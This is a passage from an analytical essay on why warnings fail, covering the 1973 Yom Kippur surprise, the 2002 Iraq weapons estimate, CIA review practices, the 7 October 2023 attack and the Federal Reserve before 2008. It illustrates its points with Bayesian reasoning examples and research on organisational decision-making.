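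As the Soviets began to leave, Zeira told his superiors on 5 October that Moscow had sent 11 cargo planes to Egypt and that most Soviet vessels had left Alexandria, which he called "very very rare". According to Ynetnews, he suggested that the Soviets might fear an Israeli attack, fear an Arab one, or have quarrelled with their allies. He concluded that "None of these things change AMAN's basic assessment", using the Hebrew acronym for his directorate.

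At 4:45 that afternoon the directorate received a message that settled which explanation was right. It reported that Syria was expelling its Soviet experts and had given its plan to go to war with Israel alongside Egypt as the reason. The government didn't hear of this until the next morning. Zeira told the commission that he didn't remember delaying the message, but Gross quotes him trying to reconstruct why he might have: he "did not assess that the message added anything to our existing assessment". In terms of Bayes's rule, this amounts to giving the message a likelihood ratio of 1, as if it were equally likely under either explanation.

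Meir's military secretary woke her at 3:50 on the morning the war began. Zvi Zamir, the head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, had met Marwan in London and learned that the attack would come that day. According to Israel State Archives' *War with Egypt and Syria breaks out*, Marwan put the chance at 99%, leaving 1% in case Sadat changed his mind. Zeira passed on the warning, but according to CIE's summary of a meeting at 8:05, he acknowledged that the Egyptians were technically ready for war and still doubted that Sadat would start one.

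The Times of Israel's *Mossad head warned* (2018) reports that Zamir also suggested Israel might avert the war by making the plan of attack public. If that had worked, Israel would have had its second false alarm in six months, and the Concept would have seemed more credible than before.

### What went wrong with the reasoning

The weakness in Zeira's readings was that he needed all of them to be true in the same week. Each was reasonable on its own, since armies do hold exercises and Syria did have a reason to fear Israel.

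Suppose that an Egyptian exercise this large, a Syrian build-up on this scale and a sudden Soviet departure each had a one-in-five chance of happening in an ordinary week. If they were independent, all three would coincide in one ordinary week in 125. If all three would also appear together before half of real attacks, the likelihood ratio is 0.5 divided by 1/125, or 62.5. An analyst who put the chance of war at 1% at the start of the week should then have raised it to about 39% by the end. These figures are invented, and the events weren't fully independent, since one scare could have set off both the Syrian deployment and the Soviet departure. Even so, it's hard to choose plausible numbers that leave war as unlikely as "lower than low", the phrase Zeira used on 5 October.

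Listing innocent explanations shows only that the evidence is inconclusive, not that its likelihood ratio is 1.

The Concept also affected what evidence Israel collected. Israel had hidden eavesdropping equipment inside Egypt, known as the "special means", which Zeira told the Agranat Commission was his insurance in case the analysts were wrong. It operated for only a few hours in the days before the war. According to most later accounts, he was unwilling to risk exposing it while he thought an attack was far off, although he denies this. The commission criticised his "exaggerated caution" in not using measures that might have revealed important information.

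Amos Gilboa, who later headed the directorate's research division, thinks the special means affair offers no particular lesson. In *Crucial Warning Goes Unheeded*, he prefers to study a warning that arrived on the afternoon of 5 October, apparently the one about the Soviet experts. But the special means were the closest thing Israel had to the anaesthetists' test. Someone who is sure that war is unlikely will sensibly refuse to risk a fragile source to check, and will therefore remain sure of it.

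A need for closure may explain why Zeira held on so long. Kruglanski and Webster (1996), in *Motivated closing of the mind*, define this need as a desire for definite knowledge on an issue. It makes people seize on an answer quickly and then freeze on it. The need varies between people, and circumstances can raise it in anyone. Bar-Joseph and Kruglanski (2003), in *Intelligence Failure and Need for Cognitive Closure*, argue that two leading intelligence officers had an unusually strong need for closure and froze on the view that an attack was unlikely.

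The commission described Zeira as a brilliant, very self-confident officer who was ready to act as final arbiter, which fits the psychological diagnosis. The diagnosis is still weak evidence, because nobody gave the officers a questionnaire in 1973 and the researchers knew the outcome. The case of Zeira's deputy, Arye Shalev, also complicates it. Shalev testified that he had been flexible about the Concept and willing to reassess it from time to time, but the commission read his department's documents and found that his estimates had never departed from it.

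Any judgement of this failure should also allow for hindsight. CIA's *President Nixon and the Role of Intelligence in the 1973 Arab-Israeli War* quotes an American review that judged the pre-war intelligence "plentiful, ominous, and often accurate" but inconclusive. An officer who treated every Egyptian mobilisation as preparation for war would have repeatedly disrupted Israel for nothing. Yet other Israelis read much of the same evidence differently at the time. Naval intelligence concluded that Egypt's fleet was preparing for war, and several of Zeira's own senior analysts privately thought an attack likely. INSS's *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War* points out that Elazar put the regular army on high alert on 5 October despite Zeira's estimate. Israelis still invoke the Concept when warnings fail, as they did after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023.

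### Iraq's missing weapons, 2002

In 1973 officers explained away facts that were in front of them. In 2002 American analysts explained away the absence of facts.

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. They had little direct evidence, but they said this was because Baghdad was so good at denial and deception that they were seeing only part of Iraq's efforts. A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb concluded in 2005 that analysts had in effect reversed the burden of proof by requiring evidence that Iraq did not have the weapons. After the invasion, American investigators found no stockpiles; Iraq had destroyed its chemical weapons in 1991.

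Some of the evidence was ambiguous. Iraq had tried to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, which the CIA took to be parts for centrifuges that enrich uranium. According to the National Security Archive, the State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed in the estimate. Specialists at the Department of Energy correctly thought the tubes were for artillery rockets. But even the State Department's bureau apparently believed that Iraq was seriously pursuing chemical and biological weapons.

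The assumption of concealment was based on experience. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors uncovered a nuclear programme much larger than Western agencies had suspected, and Iraq admitted making biological weapons only in 1995. Likelihood ratios show how this reasonable assumption can lead to an unreasonable belief that weapons exist.

If Iraq has no weapons, inspectors will find none, apart from mistakes, but they may also find none if Iraq has hidden them. The likelihood ratio of an empty search is therefore the chance that inspectors would miss real weapons, which can't be greater than 1. This means an empty search can't raise the probability that Iraq has weapons. It leaves that probability unchanged if the hiding is perfect and otherwise lowers it.

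Now take an analyst who is 90% sure of the weapons before inspections begin. If she is honest about her uncertainty, she will divide that 90% between weapons that inspectors could find and weapons hidden so well that they never would:

| | Before inspections | After a long, thorough, empty search |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons that inspectors could find | 80% | about 0% |
| Weapons hidden perfectly | 10% | about 50% |
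| No weapons | 10% | about 50% |

The search eliminates the first row, and the other two remain equally likely. She is right to become much more confident that any weapons are well hidden, but her confidence that they exist must also fall from 90% to 50%. An analyst who stays at 90% is acting as though she had expected perfect concealment all along, when she gave it a one-in-ten chance before the search.

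If an analyst counts finding weapons as proof and an empty site as concealment, her estimate can go up but never down. This is a mistake, because if finding weapons would raise the probability that they exist, failing to find them must lower it, at least slightly. Analysts can check for this mistake by writing down, before an inspection, what they would expect to see if they were wrong. If they would expect to see exactly the same thing if they were right, they can't learn from any inspection which is true, and their confidence comes entirely from what they already believed.

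### When explaining away is reasonable

Alan Jern, Kai-min Chang and Charles Kemp argued in *Belief Polarization Is Not Always Irrational* (2014) that two people can see the same evidence, revise their beliefs in opposite directions and both be reasoning correctly. This can happen when they disagree about another factor that affects what the evidence means, but not when they agree on how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis.

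Marwan is an example, because Zeira later maintained that he had been a double agent. Suppose two officers each think there is a 50% chance of war. A loyal spy warns of an attack 80% of the time when one is coming and 20% of the time when it isn't, and a double agent does the reverse. One officer is 90% sure that the spy is loyal, and the other is 90% sure that he is a double agent. For the first officer, the chance that the spy warns of war is 74% if war is coming and 26% if it isn't. For the second officer, these figures are reversed. When the spy does warn of war, the first officer correctly raises her estimate of the chance of war to 74%, and the second correctly lowers his to 26%.

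The same defence applies to part of biased assimilation. A doctor who reads a study reporting that a well-tested vaccine doesn't work should suspect the study, because flawed studies are more common than reversals of that size.

The political scientist Robert Jervis made a similar case for the Iraq analysts in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010). Saddam Hussein had owned such weapons, used them and lied about them, and he was enduring ruinous sanctions that he could apparently have ended by proving he no longer had them. Hardly anyone had a plausible alternative explanation. Jervis thinks better analysis would have made the agencies less certain but probably wouldn't have reversed their conclusion. He faults them for not noticing how much they relied on what seemed plausible rather than on specific evidence, and for overlooking what the absence of evidence implied.

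Jervis's defence is harder to apply to the months after the estimate, because by March 2003 inspectors had carried out more than 700 inspections and had a real chance of finding something.

Reinterpreting contrary evidence is reasonable when people already had grounds for the side assumption they use to explain it, and when they also let the evidence lower their confidence in that assumption. The officer who distrusts Marwan should become less sure that he is a double agent each time one of his reports proves true. Zeira's three explanations for the Soviet departure met neither condition. He had no evidence for the harmless ones, and he didn't lower his confidence in the Concept even though he needed them to defend it.

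### Do facts ever push people the wrong way?

Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported in 2010 that some American conservatives became more likely to believe Iraq had weapons of mass destruction after reading a correction saying it had none. This "backfire effect" became famous. If it were common, it would be a good reason to stop presenting evidence to people with strong frames.

Contrary evidence doesn't commonly backfire by strengthening the belief it challenges. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections with more than 10,100 people on 52 issues, choosing polarised ones where backfire seemed most likely, and reported in *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019) that no correction produced it. Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock also found no backlash in three large survey experiments, one of them on the death penalty. In *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022), Coppock argues from many such experiments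 that people with opposing politics usually move in the direction of the information, and by similar amounts.

Those experiments mostly used short, clear messages, and participants had little at stake in their answers. An ambiguous symptom may still make the anaemic girl's parents surer that the phone is to blame, but a blood test would probably change their minds.

A correction can also change people's factual beliefs without changing their frame. Nyhan and Reifler later joined Porter and Wood to test fact-checks of Donald Trump's claims during the 2016 campaign. His supporters' beliefs became more accurate, but they liked him about as much as before.

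## How organisations weaken warnings before they reach a decision

Ministers and generals seldom see the evidence behind a warning. They see a summary of a report that several people have usually edited since an analyst drafted it. Even if the analyst revised her own estimate by exactly the right amount, the published estimate may hardly change.

### From the analyst's draft to the minister's desk

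*In Further Remembrance of Jack Davis* (Bruce, 2016) reprints Davis's essay "Why Bad Things Happen to Good Analysts". Davis worked at the CIA for half a century as an analyst, manager and teacher. He thought review usually improved a paper, but he had also seen it weaken warnings that turned out to be right.

The first obstacle to a new draft is the last estimate the office published. Analysts may have spent days agreeing on its wording, and Davis noticed that some would rather ignore an awkward new report than reopen the argument. He called this "no think". Analysts can repeat the old judgment without defending it, but they have to justify a new one to everyone who agreed to the old one.

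The draft then goes through coordination, in which the offices with a stake in the subject revise it until they can all accept it. A few months before the Berlin Wall fell on 9 November 1989, a CIA analyst argued in a draft paper that the old obstacles to German reunification were no longer strong enough to rule it out. His colleagues each asked for small changes, such as softening an overstatement or correcting a misreading. A senior reviewer then removed nearly all of the argument from the key judgments, the summary at the front. On the day the Wall fell, CIA experts were explaining to President George H. W. Bush why that was unlikely to happen soon when an aide came in and urged him to turn on the television.

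In 1983 an analyst concluded in a paper that strikes and riots in the Soviet Union pointed to serious instability. The CIA's Soviet specialists spent nearly six months weakening the paper and then refused to be associated with it, so the National Intelligence Council, a separate body, published it without their agreement.

Senior people can also act as if everyone else should interpret the evidence through their frame. Davis admitted that, as the senior intelligence officer for Latin America, he held up a junior analyst's paper because it contradicted his own view of a country. He soon turned out to be wrong. People also defer to experts without being ordered to. Before the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, the chairman of the American warning committee twice wanted to raise the alarm but deferred each time to the CIA's Middle East specialists.

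A dissenter also has to think about how her record will look. Suppose she gives a coup a 20% chance, her colleagues say 2%, and the evidence supports her. Four times out of five there will be no coup, and she will look like an alarmist. Unless somebody tracks accuracy over many forecasts, her manager will learn to trust her colleagues instead. She probably also knows which answer the politicians she serves would like. Davis thought this knowledge affected analysts' judgments even when they sincerely denied it.

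Finally, somebody shortens the paper. "We think an attack unlikely, but most of this evidence is what we would expect to see before one" becomes "An attack is unlikely", which omits the point about the evidence that might have made a minister ask another question. According to Davis, the CIA long encouraged this by rewarding catchy titles and confident opening sentences and by mistaking clear writing for sound analysis.

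None of these people has to suppress anything for the warning to disappear. Say the published estimate gives a war a 5% chance and an analyst's draft puts it at 45%. Three reviewers in turn each move the figure halfway back towards the published one:

| | Chance of war |
|---|---|
| Last published estimate | 5% |
| Analyst's draft | 45% |
| After the first reviewer | 25% |
| After the second | 15% |
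| After the third | 10% |

If the analyst does exaggerate and 25% is the right answer, the first reviewer was right to tone the paper down. The other two did not know anyone had already done so, and they corrected an error that was no longer there.

Davis's cases can't tell us how often this happens, since he remembered the spoiled drafts because they later proved right.

### How disasters incubate

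In a 1976 paper, the sociologist Barry Turner compared the official inquiries into three British disasters and found similar failures in organisations outside intelligence work. One was at Aberfan in Wales, where a heap of colliery waste slid onto a village school in 1966 and killed 144 people, most of them children.

Turner concluded that such disasters have an incubation period, often lasting years. During this period, events accumulate that contradict accepted beliefs about danger, but nobody notices them or sees how they fit together. The relevant information is spread among different people. Insiders also tend to assume they understand the hazard better than the outsiders who complain about it.

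He described a third obstacle, the decoy, which is easier to overlook. An organisation deals with one well-defined problem and feels that it has dealt with the danger. People in Aberfan had complained about the fine, wet waste on the heap above them. The National Coal Board eventually stopped dumping that kind of waste, but the heap still stood on a spring.

Turner, too, studied only disasters, so his account is more useful for tracing where a warning got lost than for predicting which organisations will lose one.

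### The plan Israel already had

On 7 October 2023 about 5,000 gunmen from Hamas and other Palestinian groups broke out of Gaza, killed about 1,200 people in Israel and took 251 hostages. In 2018 Israeli intelligence had obtained a version of the attack plan, which officers called "Jericho Wall".

According to Ynet's *'Jericho Wall'*, the information reached Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu that same year. The military published its first official account of the failure in February 2025. BBC's *Israel's military failed to protect civilians, first report on 7 October attack* quotes its finding that officers who read the evidence from 2018 onwards considered the plan "unrealistic or unfeasible", an expression of Hamas's long-term hopes. The prevailing frame was that Hamas neither wanted a large war nor was preparing for one.

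In May 2022 Military Intelligence obtained a more detailed, operational version of Hamas's attack plan. Most senior officers who discussed it thought it described how Hamas meant to build up its forces. Zitun's *Military intelligence thought it 'knew everything'* reports that one of these officers, Yaron Finkelman, then head of the Operations Division, ordered preparations for a war based on the plan at a General Staff meeting on 27 July 2022. Nothing came of the order. By October 2023 Shlomi Binder was running the division, and Ynet's *IDF operations chief left in the dark on Hamas’ Oct. 7 plan* reports that nobody had briefed him about the plan.

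In November 2022, Southern Command, which was responsible for the Gaza border, wrote a document of about 60 pages on a possible campaign. Only one page covered a mass assault above ground, which the document called a "raid". The command's most extreme scenario for a surprise attack had several dozen men crossing at six to eight points, so a plan for thousands to attack went beyond anything it had prepared for.

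Witnesses told a later inquiry that only two or three non-commissioned officers in Military Intelligence had insisted Hamas could carry out the plan. One of them, known as "V", served in Unit 8200, which intercepts communications. In July 2023 she warned that a recent Hamas exercise had closely followed the plan. In an email shortly before the attack, reproduced by the American research body IDA, she told the intelligence officer of the Gaza Division and others that the plan was no longer "only on paper" and that Hamas had forces trained to carry it out. Her superiors had dismissed the scenario as imaginary.

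Others were beginning to agree with her. In the months before the attack, according to the BBC, analysts in Military Intelligence began an assessment that treated the plan as a basis for real operations. Senior intelligence officials never heard of the assessment, and neither did the chief of staff, Herzi Halevi. Halevi had previously led both Military Intelligence and Southern Command, but he learned only after the war had begun that the plan existed.

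Telling Halevi might not have changed anything, since most of the senior officers who did know about the plan discounted it. The stronger criticism is that the organisation didn't bring its evidence about the plan together. Ynet reports that some commanders who saw the plan in the year before the war didn't know that Israel had found its core in 2018. A plan that an enemy has kept and refined for five years, and then rehearsed, is much better evidence of an intention to use it than a single ambitious document, which may be an officer's fantasy. People familiar with the inquiry believe that commanders who knew this history might have asked for more troops on the border.

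Gaza also had a decoy of the kind Turner described. The General Staff worried most about Hamas's arsenal of about 15,000 rockets, so most of the intelligence effort went into tracking it. Israel had also built an expensive barrier against tunnels. Zitun recounts in *How Hamas outsmarted Israel* that Hamas designed Jericho Wall in response to that barrier. Israel trusted the barrier and so kept fewer soldiers behind it.

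### The night before the attack

Late on 6 October the Shin Bet, Israel's internal security service, noticed that Hamas operatives were activating Israeli SIM cards in Gaza. Michigan Public (2025) reports that agents dismissed this because a similar number had been activated at the same time a year earlier and nothing had happened.

Zitun writes that Hamas first planned its invasion for the Jewish High Holidays of 2022 and then postponed it. If so, the earlier activation, which agents took as proof that SIM cards were harmless, may have been part of the preparations for a real attack. The dates are uncertain, because Ynet's account puts the near misses in the spring of 2022 and 2023. But whenever an enemy can postpone an attack, an organisation that treats every warning as a false alarm if no attack follows will sometimes dismiss evidence of a real plan.

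Finkelman, who by then headed Southern Command, joined a telephone assessment at 3 a.m. In 2022 he had said that Hamas could surprise Israel only by passing an attack off as an exercise, or by letting Israel think Hamas was on alert because it feared an Israeli strike. According to the journalist Ronen Bergman, whom Zitun cites, Finkelman explained that night's signs in the same two ways. At 4:30 the head of the Shin Bet briefed his deputies and sent a small team south. The military left its forces on the border in their routine positions.

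### What the inquiries have established

The military's investigations contradict one another on whether there was any warning. One of the February 2025 reports found that nobody, even at the lowest level, had seen any sign of the event. A committee under the retired general Sami Turgeman reviewed 25 of the military's investigations and concluded in November 2025 that the surprise did not come from a lack of intelligence. According to Israel National News, the committee also credited the young women who watched the border with spotting signs well before the war. The two findings are easier to reconcile if the first is about the date and the second about the plan, since V's email said that an attack was coming but did not say on what day.

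Turgeman's committee also found that the military had not properly examined its handling of Jericho Wall, so the chief of staff gave that job to another retired general, Roni Numa, who had not finished by July 2026. His preliminary findings, reported in Arabic in Al-Araby Al-Jadeed's *We failed to understand Hamas*, are that the belief that Hamas was deterred persisted under three chiefs of staff and several heads of Military Intelligence, and that the problem was how officers interpreted the information. According to Israel National News' *October 7th massacre* (2026), Numa also blames reliance on technology and was astonished that some units thought speech-to-text software could replace Arabic specialists.

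No inquiry has yet covered the politicians. Benson (2026), in *Knesset takes step toward state inquiry into Oct. 7 attack*, reports that on 25 November 2026 Israel's parliament gave preliminary approval to a state commission, which Netanyahu opposes. The bill must pass three more votes.

No one has published how many other enemy plans and warnings from sergeants the directorate dealt with in those years, and V's superiors cannot be judged fairly without that number. If there were dozens, and all the others came to nothing, a busy colonel had some reason to doubt her, though less once Hamas had rehearsed the plan.

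### Groupthink and rigidity under threat

According to Zitun, the investigators wrote that Military Intelligence "preferred harmony and synchronization" and looked for explanations to fit the prevailing story. Many people would call this groupthink, an idea the psychologist Irving Janis introduced in 1972 to explain fiascos such as the American-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. In his theory, members of a close-knit group value agreement so much that they stop examining alternatives. He thought isolation, stress and a leader who pushes his own solution make this worse.

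Later tests have supported only part of Janis's theory of groupthink. In 1977 Matie Flowers had teams of students work on a difficult problem under trained leaders. Teams whose leader announced a preferred solution at the start proposed fewer solutions and used fewer of the available facts. Whether the members were friends or strangers made no clear difference. In 1992 Philip Tetlock and colleagues had raters score decision-making groups from historical cases, including some of Janis's own. Symptoms of groupthink were more common in groups with faulty procedures and leadership. Closeness among members and outside threat, two of the main causes in Janis's theory, did little to predict those symptoms.

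Davis had a different objection. The failures he knew involved many analysts from rival offices, and many of them liked to argue. At least a thousand people contributed in some way to the 1962 estimate that the Soviet Union would not put nuclear missiles in Cuba. Neither they nor the staff of an intelligence directorate are a small, close-knit group. A better explanation for the directorate's harmony is that subordinates knew what their commanders thought before anybody asked for their opinion. This is also the part of Janis's theory that the experiments support.

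Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton proposed in 1981 that danger makes organisations rigid. Under threat, they argued, people take in less information and fall back on what they know best, while control moves to a few people at the top. This helps if the threat is familiar and the practised response works, but does harm if the threat is new. They built the theory from earlier studies of individuals, groups and firms. Later research on companies has had mixed results, with some firms taking more risks when in trouble.

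Threat rigidity can't explain why Israel discounted the plan for five years, because the officers involved felt safe. It fits the last night better, when a few commanders consulted by phone, with little time, and settled on explanations they had used before. The investigators also found that a wish to protect valuable intelligence sources contributed to the failure to raise the alert.

### The Federal Reserve before 2008

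The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, publishes transcripts of the meetings of its interest-rate committee after about five years. Historians of intelligence failures rarely have such a full record of what people said. In 2017 the sociologists Neil Fligstein, Jonah Stuart Brundage and Michael Schultz used the transcripts to study why the committee was so slow to see the 2008 financial crisis coming.

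The researchers combined close reading with topic modelling, a statistical way of finding themes in large bodies of text. The program finds groups of words that tend to appear in the same passages. "Foreclosure", "subprime" and "mortgage" might form one cluster, and "inflation", "output" and "unemployment" another. It then estimates how much of each passage belongs to each cluster. The researchers don't specify the themes in advance, but they choose how many clusters the program should find and decide what each one means.

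The language of macroeconomics, which deals with growth, prices and jobs across the economy, dominated the meetings. Members discussed falling house prices and trouble in financial markets, but they rarely connected the two through the securities that banks had built out of mortgages, which carried losses on houses into the banking system. They also tended to interpret uncomfortable facts hopefully. Fligstein and his colleagues concluded that the committee's frame was macroeconomic theory, which didn't easily accommodate such a connection. In December 2007, which economists later identified as the start of the recession, the bank's staff were still forecasting that there wouldn't be one.

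The Federal Reserve officials at the table were the decision-makers, and they had most of the relevant facts. Their case is a good example of people receiving a warning without recognising its significance, rather than of a warning getting lost on its way up.

Counting words shows only what members talked about, and a member might have worried privately about mortgage securities without raising them. The committee would presumably also have talked mostly about growth and prices in years when nothing went wrong. Most private forecasters missed the recession too. They had similar training but worked for quite different organisations, which suggests that economists' shared beliefs mattered more than how the central bank was run.

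### Would a different organisation have done better?

Richard Betts argued in 1978 that intelligence failures are inevitable and that reorganising won't prevent them, mainly because each reform makes some other failure more likely. A government that merges its agencies so that somebody can combine their information loses independent opinions. If it keeps them separate, the information stays scattered, and a minister who receives conflicting estimates can choose the one he likes.

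Israel's experience supports Betts's claim that intelligence failures are inevitable. After 1973, Israel strengthened research outside Military Intelligence to end its monopoly on assessment, and appointed officers to argue against the prevailing view. Fifty years later, a similar belief that the enemy was deterred persisted despite these reforms. But Betts's claim means only that no reform will eliminate failures entirely. Nobody told Southern Command that the plan dated from 2018, though doing so would have taken a few minutes and required no independent opinions.

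It also matters how well intelligence organisations forecast in their ordinary work. In a 2014 study, David Mandel and Alan Barnes compared 1,514 forecasts by a Canadian strategic intelligence unit with what happened. The analysts had given numerical probabilities, which is unusual in intelligence work. They distinguished very well between events that happened and events that didn't, and their forecasts were well calibrated, meaning, for example, that events given an 80% chance happened roughly 80% of the time. Senior analysts distinguished better than junior ones. Barnes had managed the division that produced the forecasts, so he wasn't a disinterested judge, but most outcomes were clear enough to check.

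These forecasts were much better than they would have been if review always ruined forecasts. The remaining errors, though, were mostly in the direction Davis would have expected. The analysts were underconfident: events they thought likely happened even more often than they said. The underconfidence was greater for the forecasts that mattered most to policy. Important judgments were weakened somewhere between the evidence and publication, but the study can't show whether reviewers caused this or analysts hedged of their own accord.

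A unit can also be well calibrated over many ordinary questions and still fail on the rare, important ones. Suppose it gives each of fifty possible attacks a 2% chance, and one of them happens. The unit's calibration is perfect, but its government is still taken by surprise unless someone had decided beforehand that a 2% chance was worth preparing for.

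## Why policies stay in place after a warning is believed

A couple might believe a forecast of rain and still hold their wedding in a garden because they can't afford the nearest hall. If it rains, they will bear some of the consequences themselves, but a politician who does nothing about a good forecast often leaves the damage to other people or to her successor.

Suppose a river town has a one-in-five chance of a flood that would do £20 million of damage, and the mayor can prevent that damage by putting up barriers for £2 million. The barriers would prevent £4 million of damage on average, so the town should buy them. But the mayor has to spend the money this year whether or not the flood comes, and four times out of five it won't, so residents will see no benefit. If it does come, the barriers will keep the streets dry, and some residents, seeing no damage, will say the river was never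 going to reach them.

In a 2009 study of American counties, Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness. Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage.

In an opinion piece for The Cipher Brief, a former American intelligence officer argues that officials face the same problem, because one who acts on a false alarm is blamed personally, while the blame for doing nothing is spread across colleagues and predecessors. Before Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, the former officer was leading a company's intelligence team, which predicted the start of the war to within a day, and the company moved its staff in time. Moving staff is cheap and easy to reverse, though, so the company's success may only mean that people act on warnings more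 readily when they have to do less in response.

### What a warning has to persuade people of

A warning can contain three separate claims: that something will happen, that it matters to the person hearing it, and that she can do something about it. A foreign minister may accept that a massacre is likely in a distant country and still think it is none of her business, or that nothing short of sending an army would stop it.

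*Warning about War* (Meyer, De Franco and Otto, 2019) studies how the American, British and German governments, the UN, the EU and the European security organisation OSCE received warnings about four conflicts: Rwanda in 1994, Darfur in 2003, Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014. Its theory chapter, *A Theory of Conflict Warning as Persuasion in Foreign Policy*, objects to judging a warning only by whether somebody prevented the war. The chapter distinguishes between noticing a warning, accepting it, giving it priority over other business and, finally, wanting to act on it. A government that accepts a warning but goes no further will still do nothing.

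The concluding chapter, *When Are Warnings Heeded and What Can Warners Do?*, identifies six factors that most affected how far a warning got. Two were how hard the conflict was to diagnose and how much governments had at stake politically in the country. Two others were how able and credible the analysts and diplomats inside government were, and whether a few respected outsiders, such as journalists or aid workers, took up the cause. The remaining two were competition from other business and the government's existing policy.

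Historians usually blame leaders for lacking the will to act. Meyer and his colleagues reply that earlier researchers counted too many documents as warnings. Many were routine reports in which the writers had heavily hedged the alarming passages or buried them among other news.

Meyer (2020), in *Warning About Conflicts and Pandemics*, also describes the problem as ministers see it. Unlike experts, who seldom hear warnings, ministers hear them constantly, usually with a request for money, and learn to ask what the person warning them stands to gain. The people whose warnings were most effective had already earned the minister's trust, shared her broad political outlook and were willing to risk their careers. One of the most successful warnings in the study was that a conflict would upset evangelical Christians and might lose votes.

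A trusted ally has all of these advantages even when the warning is wrong. Because all four conflicts ended in violence, the study can't show how well officials resist a persuasive false warning.

### Doubling down on a bad choice

Changing a policy also means publicly admitting that the old one was a mistake. In 1976 Barry Staw tested whether people spend more on a failing course of action if they chose it themselves.

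He asked 240 business students to play the financial vice-president of an invented company. Half of them read about its two main divisions and chose one to receive $10 million for research. They then saw five years of results, in which their division had done either well or badly, and divided another $20 million between the two. The other half made only the second decision, after reading that a different executive had made the first. On average, they gave the division that had received the original money these shares of the $20 million:

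| | Division did well | Division did badly |
|---|---|---|
| Another executive had chosen it | $8.4 million | $9.4 million |
| The student had chosen it | $9.2 million | $13.1 million |

Students who had picked a losing division gave it nearly $4 million more than students who had inherited one. Staw called this escalation of commitment and thought people were trying to justify their first decision.

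Spending more on a declining division can be sensible, since it may be declining for lack of research. But the students who inherited their division could have reasoned the same way, so this doesn't explain why those who chose theirs spent more. A better objection is that the choosers had picked the division they thought more promising, and so had some reason to keep backing it. That probably explains only a small part of the gap, because when the division did well, the choosers gave it less than $1 million more than the others did.

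Later researchers have had mixed results. In 1993 Scott Armstrong, Nicole Coviello and Barbara Safranek ran seven comparisons with 365 people, on decisions that included advertising and product design, and found little sign of escalation. But a 2012 meta-analysis of several decades of studies, by Dustin Sleesman and colleagues, found that people tended to put more into a failing course of action if they were responsible for starting it.

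Some evidence also comes from real organisations. In a 1997 study of 132 Californian banks over nine years, Staw and two colleagues found that banks were more likely to recognise bad loans and write them off after their senior managers had left. New managers gain by blaming early losses on their predecessors, so they may have written off some loans too eagerly. Still, if the finding also applies to governments, replacing a minister may do more to end a failing policy than sending the same minister another warning.

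### Why governments do nothing and then do too much

Staw's students decided alone, whereas a government needs the agreement of ministries, committees and legislators, who can attend to only a few subjects at once. In *The Politics of Attention* (2005), the political scientists Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner argue that governments therefore ignore the signs of a growing problem until the pressure becomes too strong to resist, and then change a great deal at once, much as friction holds a geological fault still until it slips.

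Suppose a rising river means a country's flood budget should grow by 3% a year. Reopening the budget starts such a fight that ministers attempt it only when the gap reaches 30%, so spending stays flat for about nine years and then jumps by 30%. Someone looking only at the first eight years would conclude that ministers were ignoring the evidence, while someone looking only at the ninth might think they had panicked.

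Jones and Baumgartner tested the theory on yearly percentage changes in dozens of categories of American federal spending since the Second World War. They reasoned that if officials responded in proportion to many separate pieces of information, the changes should form a bell curve, with plenty of moderate ones. They compared the real changes with a bell curve using kurtosis, a measure of how much of the variation comes from a few extreme cases. Kurtosis is the average of the fourth power of each change's distance from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. Every bell curve has a kurtosis of 3, whatever its width.

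If 49 of 100 programmes grow by 2%, 49 shrink by 2%, one grows by 40% and one shrinks by 40%, the kurtosis of the changes is about 40. If the changes followed a bell curve with the same variance, only about a quarter of the programmes would change by 2% or less, and a 40% change would almost never happen. American budgets had a kurtosis far above 3, the value for a bell curve, with a tall peak near zero, few moderate changes and a few very large ones. Researchers have since found the same shape in other Western democracies.

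The bell curve is a debatable benchmark because wars and financial crises also come in jumps, so even if a government responded perfectly to them, its budget would change in jumps. Jones, Tracy Sulkin and Heather Larsen offered better evidence for friction in 2003, when they compared different kinds of political decision in the same country. Election results were fairly close to a bell curve, while budgets, which many people have to agree on, were much further from it.

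A large jump in spending can leave the thinking behind a policy untouched. The political scientist Peter Hall separated the two in a 1993 study of British economic policy, in which he described three orders of change:

- in a first-order change, officials alter the settings of a tool they already use, for instance by raising interest rates;
- in a second-order change they adopt a new tool, as the Treasury did in 1976 when it set cash limits on departments' spending;
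- in a third-order change the government replaces the goals and the theory behind the policy, which amounts to replacing its frame.

Britain's third-order change was the move from Keynesian economics, in which governments managed demand to keep unemployment low, to monetarism, which put controlling inflation first. In the 1970s inflation and unemployment rose together, which the Keynesian models handled badly, and governments tried several repairs that failed. Hall thought officials could make first- and second-order changes largely by themselves, but the third-order change took a public argument and the election of a new government, because the experts no longer agreed on which facts mattered.

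### Ukraine, 2021–2022

In autumn 2021 American and British intelligence agencies came to believe that Russia was preparing to invade all of Ukraine. Avril Haines, the American director of national intelligence, presented their case to NATO's intelligence chiefs in mid-November. Most of the chiefs were sceptical, according to Taipei Times' *The Phone Call* (2026), which draws on more than 100 interviews.

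French and German officials saw the same troops at the border but thought Vladimir Putin was bluffing, because an invasion looked likely to fail. Even if only 10% of Ukrainians resisted, as Moscow apparently expected, that would be four million people, too many for the force Russia had assembled. Some officials also remembered the American claims about Iraq in 2003. There had been a recent false alarm as well, when the Russian build-up of spring 2021 ended with an announcement that the exercises were over.

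Governments that thought Putin was bluffing had failed to revise a forecast or a frame. *Blinded by Bias* (Sweijs, van Aken and colleagues, 2025) separates them from governments that believed the warning, classifying 22 NATO members by what each thought and did before the invasion. Ten thought a full-scale invasion likely, and eight of those sent Ukraine military aid. None of the twelve that thought it unlikely did so, apart from a very limited Dutch offer days before the war.

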